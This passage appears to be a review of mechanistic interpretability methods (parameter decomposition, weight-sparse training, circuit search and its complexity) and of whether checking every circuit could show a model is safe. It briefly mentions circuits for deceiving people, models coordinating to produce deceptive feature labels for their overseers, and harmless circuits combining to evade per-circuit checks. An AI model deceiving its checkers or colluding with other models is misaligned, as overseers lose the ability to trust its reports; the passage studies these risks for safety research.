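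The fourth property keeps circuits separate. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a small network built like Gibson's exact construction, with 64 circuits in layers of width 21. The weights of eight circuits that share a block of neurons can add up to a single rank-one piece. A penalty on total importance alone would not separate them, because it is the same for one piece used 800 times as for eight pieces used 100 times each. The extra penalty multiplies the number of uses by roughly its logarithm. The merged piece gets a penalty of 800 × log₂ 801, or about 7,700, while the eight separate pieces get about 5,300 in total.

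### Counting the pieces

The researchers allowed 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 weight matrices (they left out the two that convert tokens to activations and back). The decomposition used 9,972 of these pieces and needed an average of 205 per token. When they repeated it with between half and four times as many pieces available, the number in use, counted by a slightly different criterion, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of pieces used therefore seems to depend more on the model than on how many are available, unlike the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder or transcoder.

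Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, for a total of at most 18,432, so the method found fewer pieces in use than the matrices have dimensions. This agrees with Bushnaq's remark that early decompositions of GPT-2 rarely found more parts than a layer has neurons. But the method counted a piece as in use only if its average importance was above one in a million. It would not have counted a piece that stored a fact needed on one token in ten million, and such facts may make up much of what a large model stores.

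The pieces also still have to be grouped into circuits. The model needed 162 pieces to predict a closing angle bracket after "< u", and many of them probably help with other predictions too. Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces that are important on the same tokens, but they did not tune this procedure carefully. It cannot group pieces that do one job at different tokens, as happens when attention copies information to a later token.

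How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which of them are on. One way to express the loss is as the share of the original training after which the model had performed equally well:

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random factors for unneeded pieces | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

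For comparison, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million latents raised the loss to a level equivalent to using 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute, though the two models being compared may not have used their training equally well.

The adversary's test is harder. After 20 search steps, the adversary had shifted the output probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.83, and the output still made some sense. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces can therefore wreck the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, because an adversary can exploit faint noise in circuits that are not in use. But they do not know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

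A weaker test can make a circuit look simpler than it is. The researchers found 14 pieces that were enough to predict the bracket after "< u , v" when they scaled all the others according to their importance. The prediction from those 14 pieces failed completely under the adversary's test. In a forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers suggest that most earlier methods for finding circuits may have the same weakness, since few use an adversary.

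The pieces cover attention, which attribution graphs leave unexplained. In the second layer, several attention heads (units that each compute their own attention pattern) attend to recent tokens. Removing one piece greatly reduced this behavior, while removing any other piece of the same matrix had little effect. In another experiment, the researchers edited one piece by hand so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. They had chosen this task because it looked easy, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did it with fewer side effects.

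### Whether weights split this way at all

The best check on a decomposition is a network whose circuits are already known. Parameter decomposition has passed such checks on toy models, including some with features in superposition. It is less certain whether it can separate computations that share neurons. One toy model from 2025 had 50 neurons for 100 functions, but Bhagat and colleagues found that it probably did not compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a toy model partly to provide a proper test, with a solution they had worked out in advance, but they had not yet tried the decomposition methods on it.

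All versions of the method assume that a network's weights are a sum of one part per mechanism. Olah and colleagues doubt this. Suppose a layer stores two features in one dimension, as +1 and −1, and the next step has to double both, which a single weight of 2 does. If each circuit contributed its own part, each part would be 2 and the sum would be 4, which is too large. The combined weight is closer to the maximum of the parts than to their sum. One could call the shared weight a single component, but this is less natural when features overlap less neatly and their weights are only partly shared.

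The output weights of a neuron layer, which write its results back to the residual stream, raise a related problem. Input weights could plausibly consist of one part per circuit, each reading the inputs to its circuit. Building the output weights the same way means reading out every circuit separately, which made Bushnaq and Mendel's original construction too noisy. A trained network may instead write back the results of many circuits through one shared transformation. A decomposition would then find separate input parts but no matching output parts, so it would describe the weights accurately without dividing them into circuits.

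### Larger models, one matrix at a time

In the same forum post, the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Other groups have had trouble with it on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, used it on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They then asked a language model to find the odd one out among five texts, four on which the same piece was active and one on which a different piece was active. It was right 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

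Their own method scored 62 percent. It finds latents and weight pieces together, with each latent switching one piece on or off, and compares the result with the matrix's output, not the whole model's. They applied it to a matrix in the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen-3-8B. But they set the number of pieces (36,864) and the average number active per token (32) in advance, so neither number is a measurement. They also dropped the requirement that the model work with any combination of unneeded pieces. In the original method, that requirement discourages splitting one mechanism into many.

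Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each unit between the two factors connects only a few inputs to a few outputs. They did this for one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B and for all 48 attention and neuron matrices of the smallest GPT-2. Those 48 matrices have about 85 million weights, three times as many as Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. When they replaced all 48 together, they needed further training to keep small errors from building up. The resulting units are convenient for finding the circuit behind a given task, but researchers still have to supply the task.

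A commenter on the forum post questioned whether the method should look for sparsity. The method favors pieces that matter on few tokens, but the circuits most worth finding, such as ones for deceiving people, might be active on a large share of tokens once a model has learned to use them.

### Training networks that are easier to read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train a network that is easier to separate into circuits, instead of trying to separate an ordinary one after training. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep shrinks during training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

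The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For every task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and other single channels) that could perform it with every other node fixed at its average activation. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

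The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

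A less tidy circuit closes nested lists. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text to measure how deeply the list is nested. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did, even in ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that they understood the mechanism. But their account covers six channels with 283 connections and leaves out 59 other nodes with 1,217 connections. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

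Single weights in such networks can also be interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automated search for a rule that explains when each weight matters. The search found a rule for up to 20 to 30 percent of the nonzero weights with a large effect on the loss, compared with at most 3 percent in ordinary models. Most of the important weights in the sparse models therefore remain unexplained.

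The sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues expect them never to approach the efficiency of ordinary models, which would rule out building a leading model this way. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, a wider network is both more capable and easier to interpret. But the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues hope eventually to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020.

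To learn about ordinary models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing one and connected the two with bridges. Before every attention and neuron layer, a bridge translates the activations of one model into those of the other. Training encourages accurate translation and good text prediction by a mixture of layers from both models. They could then change a node in the sparse model and carry the change over to the ordinary one. Changing the node for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to use the other type. Similarly changing a node that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

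Each of these experiments used four-layer models and changed one node. The results suggest that both models represent the same feature, but not that they process it with the same circuit. The ordinary model could also contain circuits with no counterpart in the sparse one.

### What a complete list would need

| Method | What it recovers | Largest model | What a complete list still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
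| Attribution graphs | Latents and links behind one output | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Links that hold on all inputs, and the causes of attention |
| Parameter decomposition with an adversary | Pieces of nearly all the weights | 67 million parameters | A reliable grouping into circuits, and enough robustness |
| Later decompositions | Pieces of single matrices, or of all layers in a small model | 27 billion parameters for one matrix, the smallest GPT-2 for all layers | A number of pieces that the researchers do not choose |
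| Weight-sparse training | Whole circuits for chosen tasks | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Circuits for tasks nobody chose, and for ordinary models |

Parameter decomposition comes closest to producing a list because its results are meant to combine. If one set of pieces explains the model's output on one input and a second set explains its output on another, the model should still give the right output on both inputs when both sets are switched on. Researchers could then merge explanations until they covered everything the model does. The adversary's success after a few hundred steps suggests that merging would not yet be safe. A trillion-parameter model also has about 36,000 times as many weights as the 28 million that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

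All these methods depend on the text that researchers run through the model. If none of this text activates a circuit, the circuit would not appear in any attribution graph, and both decomposition and pruning would treat its weights as unnecessary.

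## Searching every possible subnetwork

Most circuit research starts from a task, such as the "Mary and John" exercise, and looks for the part of a network that performs it. The surest way to find that part would be to test every possible subnetwork. The number of parameters limits how many circuits a network can hold, but the number of subnetworks to test doubles with each added connection.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) treats the smallest GPT-2 as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and neuron layers, and an edge connects two nodes if one takes the other's output as input. The graph has about 32,000 edges. A subnetwork keeps some edges and switches off the rest, so there are about 2³²⁰⁰⁰ subnetworks, or 10⁹⁶³³. At one independent circuit per parameter, the model could hold only about 10⁸ circuits.

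The search is infeasible whatever the exact number of edges. The percentages that Chen and colleagues report for their GPT-2 circuits imply about 32,500 edges rather than 32,000, which multiplies the number of subnetworks by 10¹⁵⁰. Knowing the size of the circuit in advance wouldn't make the search feasible either. There are about 10²¹⁰ ways to choose 68 edges, the size of one circuit that Conmy and colleagues found. A computer that tested a trillion subnetworks a second for three years could test every subnetwork of a network with only 66 edges.

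### What to search for

A search also needs a definition of success. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network to show how much depends on it. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

- Node 1 computes x₂.
- Nodes 2 and 3 both compute x₁.
- Nodes 4 and 5 both compute x₁ XOR x₂.
- Node 6 is always 0.

The output is 1 if an odd number of nodes are 1. The duplicate nodes cancel, so the output always equals x₂. Of the 64 subsets of nodes, 16 give this output on every input. Researchers usually want a small circuit, but "minimal" can mean at least four things:

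| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is a node whose removal breaks it | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | Nodes 1 to 5 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | Nodes 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | Node 1 |

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call a circuit sufficient if it reproduces the full network's output by itself, either on one chosen input or on all inputs. They call a set of neurons necessary if it shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit. In the toy network, nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a necessary set because each of the 16 working subsets contains at least one of them. Reliably removing a behavior requires disabling a necessary set, since disabling one sufficient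 circuit may leave others intact.

### How hard the search is

Adolfi and colleagues worked out how the difficulty of such searches grows with network size. Their theorems apply to multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of neurons and are also part of every transformer.

Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but every known method for finding one can take time that grows faster than any power of the network's size. The problem is harder if the circuit has to work on all inputs, because checking even one proposed circuit may require considering every input. Finding a small necessary set and counting the sufficient circuits are both at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

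Accepting an approximate answer does not generally help. Under standard assumptions, many of these problems have no fast method that always comes within a fixed number of neurons of the best answer or within any chosen percentage of it, and no fast method that finds the best answer with high probability. Many also remain hard for networks with few layers.

Some easier problems are tractable. A binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit for one input. It puts the neurons in any order and removes the first half. If the rest still works, it removes more, and otherwise it puts some back. Repeated halving finds a point where removing one more neuron breaks the circuit. For 32,000 neurons, this takes about 15 tests. Checking whether removing any neurons from a small group changes the output is also feasible, since a small group has few subsets.

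The worst-case hardness results rule out a fast method that works on every network, including networks built to encode a difficult puzzle. Trained networks may be easier, and engineers routinely solve large practical examples of NP-complete problems. But nobody has shown that training produces easy networks, so a method that works well on GPT-2 isn't guaranteed to work on the next model. The theorems also have little bearing on methods such as parameter decomposition, which split the weights without looking for the smallest circuit for a task.

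### Networks small enough to search completely

Méloux and colleagues avoided the problem by using tiny networks. Their XOR network, the one with 85 perfect circuits, has only 18 connections, which have 262,144 subsets. A network with five neurons in each hidden layer instead of three has 40 connections and about a trillion subsets, so they had to skip the denser networks.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". For each formula, they looked for neurons that match its intermediate steps, meaning that changing a step in the formula has the same effect on the output as changing the matching neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula, so by this standard the network runs both algorithms.

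As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match to an algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any of these can complete any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

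Yavuz's search of all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons covers only a small part of each language model, but it suggests that exhaustive searches may sometimes be unnecessary. Adding up the effects of the individual neurons predicted most of the variation between subsets, with a typical R² of 0.84 to 0.90 depending on the model. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs clearly interacted. Twelve measurements would therefore have given a fair approximation of all 4,096, but not a reliable list of which subsets change the answer.

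### Why so many subnetworks work

Chen and colleagues argue that a task has many circuits partly because there are so many subnetworks. If each edge adds a small amount to the model's preference for the right answer, a subnetwork's preference is the sum over its edges. Suppose there are 40 edges, each adding between 0 and 1. They have about a trillion subsets, all with sums between 0 and 40. Dividing that range into 40,000 steps of 0.001 puts an average of 27 million subsets in each step. Many very different subsets must therefore give almost the same result, and small differences don't change the answer if the model prefers it by a wide enough margin. The argument assumes that the effects of edges approximately add up, which may not hold when many edges are switched off at once.

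Chen and colleagues searched for the "Mary and John" circuit 20 times. The circuits they found used 7,382 different edges in total but had only 11 in common. Those 11 edges alone scored over 90 percent. Because 11 edges have only 2,048 subsets, the researchers could then search them all, and they found three edges that scored 86.7 percent without the rest of the network.

These three edges seemed central to the mechanism. When the researchers removed them from the circuits already found, the average score fell to 52.3 percent, and new searches that excluded them found no circuit that scored above 80 percent. But when the researchers split the task in two by the order of the names, the searches found good circuits for each half without the three edges. Whether an edge is necessary can therefore depend on how broadly researchers define the task.

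The results also depend on which parts the circuits are made of. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 study of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of neurons. Component circuits were very similar across examples of the same task, but they overlapped heavily between tasks because they used mostly the same neuron layers. Neuron circuits were specific to their task but varied from example to example.

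### Whether a unique circuit is needed

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to their results, one of which is to accept multiple explanations. If researchers want to predict or control what a network does, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough, even if it is not the only one.

Others involve stricter criteria. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and justify what it leaves out, or in testing it in several independent ways. They also think there may be no realistic criterion that would leave exactly one explanation.

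Different circuits may also describe the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task, where a model that has seen "A B C D" has to continue a later "A B C" with "D". The researchers varied how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, as though each model had separate mechanisms for them.

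Further tests found no good evidence of separate mechanisms. Edges that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Swapping tests also showed that the internal activations for rare and common tokens were interchangeable. The same tests did detect the difference in small transformers trained to use two different rules, so the tests can tell mechanisms apart.

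This makes the many circuits for one task less of a problem, but it does not make them countable. Listing a model's mechanisms would require running such tests on every pair of circuits that might be the same. The result covers only copying and, in a smaller replication, grammatical agreement. The researchers did not look for differences between features inside a component.

### Searching without trying everything

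Conmy and colleagues introduced the best-known greedy search, ACDC. It starts with the full graph and works backward from the output, testing one edge at a time. It replaces the signal on that edge with its value on a different prompt where the task doesn't arise. If the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. This takes about 32,000 tests for the smallest GPT-2.

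In one experiment, GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which other researchers had already found by hand.

A greedy search can stop too early. In the toy network, node 6 is the only one that can be removed from the full set without changing the output. A greedy search therefore stops with five nodes, although node 1 would be enough. Hadad and colleagues compare the number of tests that different searches need with what they guarantee. With 32,000 edges, the figures are roughly:

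| Search | Tests | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving | 15 | Quasi-minimal |
| One greedy pass | 32,000 | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Greedy passes until nothing can be removed | Up to 5 × 10⁸ | Locally minimal |
| Every subset | 10⁹⁶³³ | Cardinally minimal |

These guarantees assume a fixed standard for whether a circuit still works. ACDC's threshold limits the error from each removal but not the total, so small errors can add up.

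The result of a greedy search also depends on the order in which it considers the edges. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, but when Chen and colleagues changed the order, ACDC found different circuits at the same threshold. The circuits averaged 353 edges, and only 174 edges appeared in every run. Conmy and colleagues also found that ACDC tends to miss parts that work against the right answer, because removing them doesn't hurt performance.

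The result also depends on what replaces a neuron's activation. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model's answers depended on, with no sign that it differed between capitals such as Paris and Stockholm.

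Gradient methods are much faster because they estimate the importance of every edge at once. The estimate for an edge is

(replacement value − normal value) × slope,

where the slope is how fast the score for the task changes as the edge's value changes. As *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, this takes only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, which computes all the slopes. The method in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) then ranks the edges by the size of the estimate and keeps as many of the top ones as the researcher chooses.

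The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with an edge's value. Suppose that the score is the square of that value, which is normally 0, and that the replacement value is 1. The true effect is 1, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. The estimate is also 0 if the score is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, and the slope there is 0. *SAGE* (2024) partly remedies this by using slopes from several points between the normal value and the replacement. Chen and colleagues also found that the gradient method selected different edges when they changed only the names in the "Mary and John" prompts, even though the task stayed the same.

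Any method that considers edges separately can miss edges that back each other up. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of their three core edges from the full GPT-2, the model still scored at least 99.8 percent, but when they removed any two, it scored about 31 percent. Testing each edge on its own would have suggested that none of the three mattered.

### Circuits with proofs

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so it may fail on inputs just outside the sample. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a circuit works on a continuous range of inputs, such as all slight alterations of an image. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network that sends the same input to both. A program called a verifier then checks, by mathematical proof, that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance.

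They tested this on four small image classifiers, using the same greedy search with and without proofs:

| Classifier | Sampled circuits that passed the proof | Time with sampling | Time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small color photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
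| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

Most circuits that looked correct on samples failed on some nearby input. All the circuits from the search with proofs passed, and they were at most about a quarter larger on average, but the search took thousands of times as long.

Proofs can also make the greedy search more reliable. If adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, one greedy pass always finds a subset-minimal circuit. The toy network doesn't have this property, since node 1 works alone but fails when node 2 is added. Hadad and colleagues show that a stricter test can ensure the property. The circuit has to work for every combination of values the parts outside it could take, not just for one fixed replacement. Adding a part back then only gives that part values the test has already covered.

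Under the same strict test, researchers can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest without trying every subset. Hadad and colleagues look for small groups of parts that break every circuit when disabled, much like the necessary sets of Adolfi and colleagues. Every working circuit must contain at least one part from each group, so no circuit can be smaller than the smallest set that includes a part from every group. In some runs, the greedy search had already found a circuit of that size.

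In these experiments, the groups had at most three parts. The GPT-2 graph has about 5.5 trillion groups of three edges, and each would need its own proof. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) prove that a circuit doesn't depend on one or two of the examples used to find it. This guarantee is weaker, but it works on larger networks. They run an existing search 1,000 times, each time on a random selection of the examples, and keep only the parts that nearly every run includes. In their standard setting for images, each example has a 60 percent chance of being left out of a run, and a part is kept only if more than 95 percent of the runs include it.

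Changing one example doesn't affect the 60 percent of runs that leave it out. A part's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, which leaves it above 55 percent, still a majority. Two changes could lower the share by 64 points, so this setting guarantees stability only against one. With larger sets of examples, the guarantee can cover up to 59 changes.

The certified circuits were also smaller. For the "Mary and John" exercise in GPT-2, the circuit from an ordinary gradient search needed 30 percent of the edges to get every answer right, and the certified circuit needed 13 percent. That is still about 4,000 edges, far more than in the sparsest circuits Chen and colleagues found for the same exercise. The certificate applies to one search method and one set of examples, so two methods could produce certified circuits for the same task that contain different edges.

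## Whether every circuit could be checked

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues hoped for a complete list of a network's features, so that researchers could make statements beginning "no feature in this network". This strategy is known as enumerative safety. Ordinary testing can't support such statements, because it shows only what a model did on the inputs somebody tried. A complete list of features or circuits would also cover untried inputs, provided that everything the network does comes from the entries on it.

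That condition may not hold. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the plan to check whether every feature is safe, because the plan depends on features accounting for everything a network computes. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention another condition in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The number of possible internal states grows exponentially with a model's size, and they see no way to search all these states unless the states split into independent components that people can understand one at a time. A list of features is far shorter than a list of their combinations, but it helps only if understanding each feature separately is enough to check the network.

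### Training is not inspection

The lookup-table essay expresses a different hope, that thorough safety training could "exhaustively or near-exhaustively check and select" a model's circuits. The only limit on alignment would then be how much computation developers use for it.

Training scores the model's answer and changes each weight according to how much a small change in it would have improved the score. A circuit that no training example activates gets no correction, like a dead latent in an autoencoder. With 100 circuits active per token, activating each of a billion circuits once takes at least ten million tokens, and activating each of a quadrillion takes at least ten trillion. The actual number is much higher because common circuits activate repeatedly. If circuit frequencies follow Zipf's law, the rarest of the billion is active about once in 200 million tokens.

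Training doesn't check each circuit that is active on an input, because the score depends only on the model's answer. Suppose a circuit pushes the model toward a harmful answer. Training can improve the score by weakening that circuit or by strengthening another one that suppresses it. In the second case, the harmful circuit remains and will still affect the answer on any input that activates it but not the suppressor.

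Safety training can still make a model much safer, but the evidence that it worked comes from the model's behavior on the inputs people tested. A list of all its circuits was supposed to provide better evidence.

### The price of a check

At one second of processor time per circuit, checking a billion circuits would take about 32 processor-years, a trillion would take 32,000, and a quadrillion would take 32 million. A million processors working in parallel would finish the trillion in 12 days and the quadrillion in 32 years.

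One second is an arbitrary figure, but in July 2024 the research group EleutherAI timed a similar job, in which a language model writes a label for each latent in a sparse autoencoder and then tests the label. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a single graphics processor, writing a label took about 3.1 seconds, and testing it on five examples took 4.3. A full test used 70 examples, so labeling one latent and fully testing the label took about 63 seconds.

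Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) give prices for two such tests in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection, the language model reads the label and picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some words marked and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the latent. Writing a label costs 0.02 cents, while running both tests on 100 examples costs about 1.3 cents, more than 60 times as much.

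| Circuits | One second each | Label and one test, 63 seconds | Label and both tests, 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 32 processor-years | 2,000 processor-years | $13 million |
| 10¹² | 32,000 processor-years | 2 million processor-years | $13 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million processor-years | 2 billion processor-years | $13 trillion |

A trillion parameters have room for about ten billion independent circuits of 100 parameters each. At these prices, labeling and testing ten billion latents would cost about $130 million, which a large AI company could afford.

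Checking circuits would cost more than labelling latents, because a label describes only when one latent is active, while a check would have to cover a circuit's inputs, its outputs and the steps between them. The price also depends on the test. An older method, in which a language model predicts a latent's activation on every token, would cost about $2.2 billion for a billion latents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

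### What the labels are worth

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels fit the passages they were supposed to describe. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing scores and 0.59 with the detection scores, where 1 would mean people and the test put the labels in the same order. The tests are useful for sorting labels but don't replace human judgment.

EleutherAI also ran the test in reverse, giving a language model 300 labels and asking it to write passages that would activate the latent each one described. For a significant fraction of the labels, the passages did not activate the latent. The model may have written poor passages, or the labels may have been too broad. For example, if a latent responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a model given a label that mentions only "stop" will write many passages that don't activate it.

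The tests themselves have flaws. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 latents. The language models that took the test scored 0.838 on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on correctly marked and incorrectly marked examples (guessing gives 0.5). A rule that ignored the label and only counted the marks scored 0.969, because the software that built the test put an average of 3.6 marks on the incorrect examples and 1.9 on the correct ones.

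This rule required knowing how many marks the incorrect examples carried. A rule without that information still scored 0.902 on 500 other latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Chen does not show that the language models exploited the marks, or that published rankings of latents are wrong. On passages without such cues, one scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right label, and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. Labels therefore carry information, but a score of 0.84 doesn't mean 84 percent of them are right.

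No answer key exists for checking the labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, point out that language models now both write the labels and grade them, with little human oversight. They also cite findings that models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels. This would be a serious weakness in a safety check, because the models doing the checking might share the faults they are looking for. Kim and colleagues built a tool that compares labels from three models under three tests, treats agreement as a sign of reliability and directs people to the doubtful cases. People label a small number of latents by hand, and a classifier extends their judgments to the rest. Three experts used the tool on 16,384 latents. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between models may only reflect a shared bias.

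Some faults can't be seen when each latent is examined separately. For example, two latents might divide mathematical terms between them for no discernible reason. Each would look like a good mathematics latent, but someone who monitored only one would miss the terms that activate the other.

A label may also correctly describe what activates a latent but miss its effect on the model's output, which matters more for safety. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes a model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple pattern. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) separates three claims about a sentiment feature, each of which needs its own test: that it predicts sentiment, that researchers can use it to change the sentiment of a text, and that the model itself uses it to determine sentiment.

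Even a small error rate also produces many errors across a billion circuits. Suppose that a thousand of the circuits are harmful and that the check is right 99.9 percent of the time on both harmful and harmless circuits. It would miss about one harmful circuit and flag the other 999, along with about a million harmless ones. Someone would then have to go through all the flagged circuits with a better check.

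### Harmless circuits in combination

Even if every check were perfect and every circuit passed, the network could still be harmful. Suppose someone converts a harmful message into numbers from 0 to 26. One circuit stores a list of random numbers in the same range, and another stores the message minus those numbers, wrapping around from 0 to 26. Each list is random by itself, so inspecting either circuit alone could not reveal the message. A third circuit that only adds the two lists, with the same wraparound, would recover it.

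Training is unlikely to produce anything so contrived, but more ordinary combinations of circuits can also be harmful. For example, one circuit might retrieve where a person works, another might imitate a colleague's writing style, and a third might write payment requests. Each is useful on its own, but together they can produce a fraudulent email.

Checking every combination of circuits directly is infeasible. A billion circuits form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, which would take 16 billion processor-years to check at one second each. There are about 10⁷⁴² ways for 100 of the circuits to be active at once. Almost none of these combinations will ever occur, since a model that processes 10¹⁵ tokens can produce at most 10¹⁵ of them. But nobody knows in advance which ones will occur, and people who want to misuse a model can search for unusual ones.

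The task shrinks if only connected circuits matter. If each circuit reads from 20 others, there are 2 × 10¹⁰ connections, and checking them at one second each would take about 630 processor-years. But there would be 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chains of five circuits, which would take about five million processor-years at the same rate.

A better approach would be to find a property that the whole network must have if every circuit has it. For example, if every circuit keeps its outputs below some limit whenever its inputs are below that limit, the whole network does too, so checking the circuits one by one is enough. "Does not deceive" seems hard to express in this form, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model represents as true as well as on what it writes, and different circuits may handle the two.

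A commenter on the lookup-table essay raised the same problem. Even if each circuit were a single logic gate, the circuits could be combined into arbitrary programs, so shallow circuits allow almost any behavior. Another commenter agreed that models probably contain many shallow circuits, but expected them to run in series, with each output determining which circuit runs next. This commenter thought a large enough structure of this kind could be very good at pursuing goals.

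The essay's author replied to related objections by arguing that little information passes from one step of a chain of thought to the next, since each token a model writes carries only about ten bits. The author compared a chain of thought to a row of people who each hear what the others have said, think for about a second and add one word. The author thought general-purpose search probably needs longer uninterrupted computation than that.

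Commenters answered that a model can also use its internal states at earlier tokens, which it reads through attention and which hold far more than ten bits. This route is limited because information can only move to later layers, and a model has about a hundred of them. The author conceded that the essay's conclusions were much more speculative than its picture of circuits, and wrote in the essay that long chains of thought might make the whole argument moot.

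Even in very simple models, features can activate one another through the text the model writes. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, and found features that work together like a finite state automaton, a machine that steps through a fixed set of states. One feature makes certain tokens more likely, and when the model writes one of those tokens, the token activates the next feature. A list of the connections inside the network would not include these links, because they run through the text.

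### Rare circuits and missing entries

Language models contain information about people who are barely known to the public. Elhage and colleagues give several of themselves as examples, and presume that their names make up far less than one in a million tokens. A circuit that is active that rarely may have few examples from which to label it.

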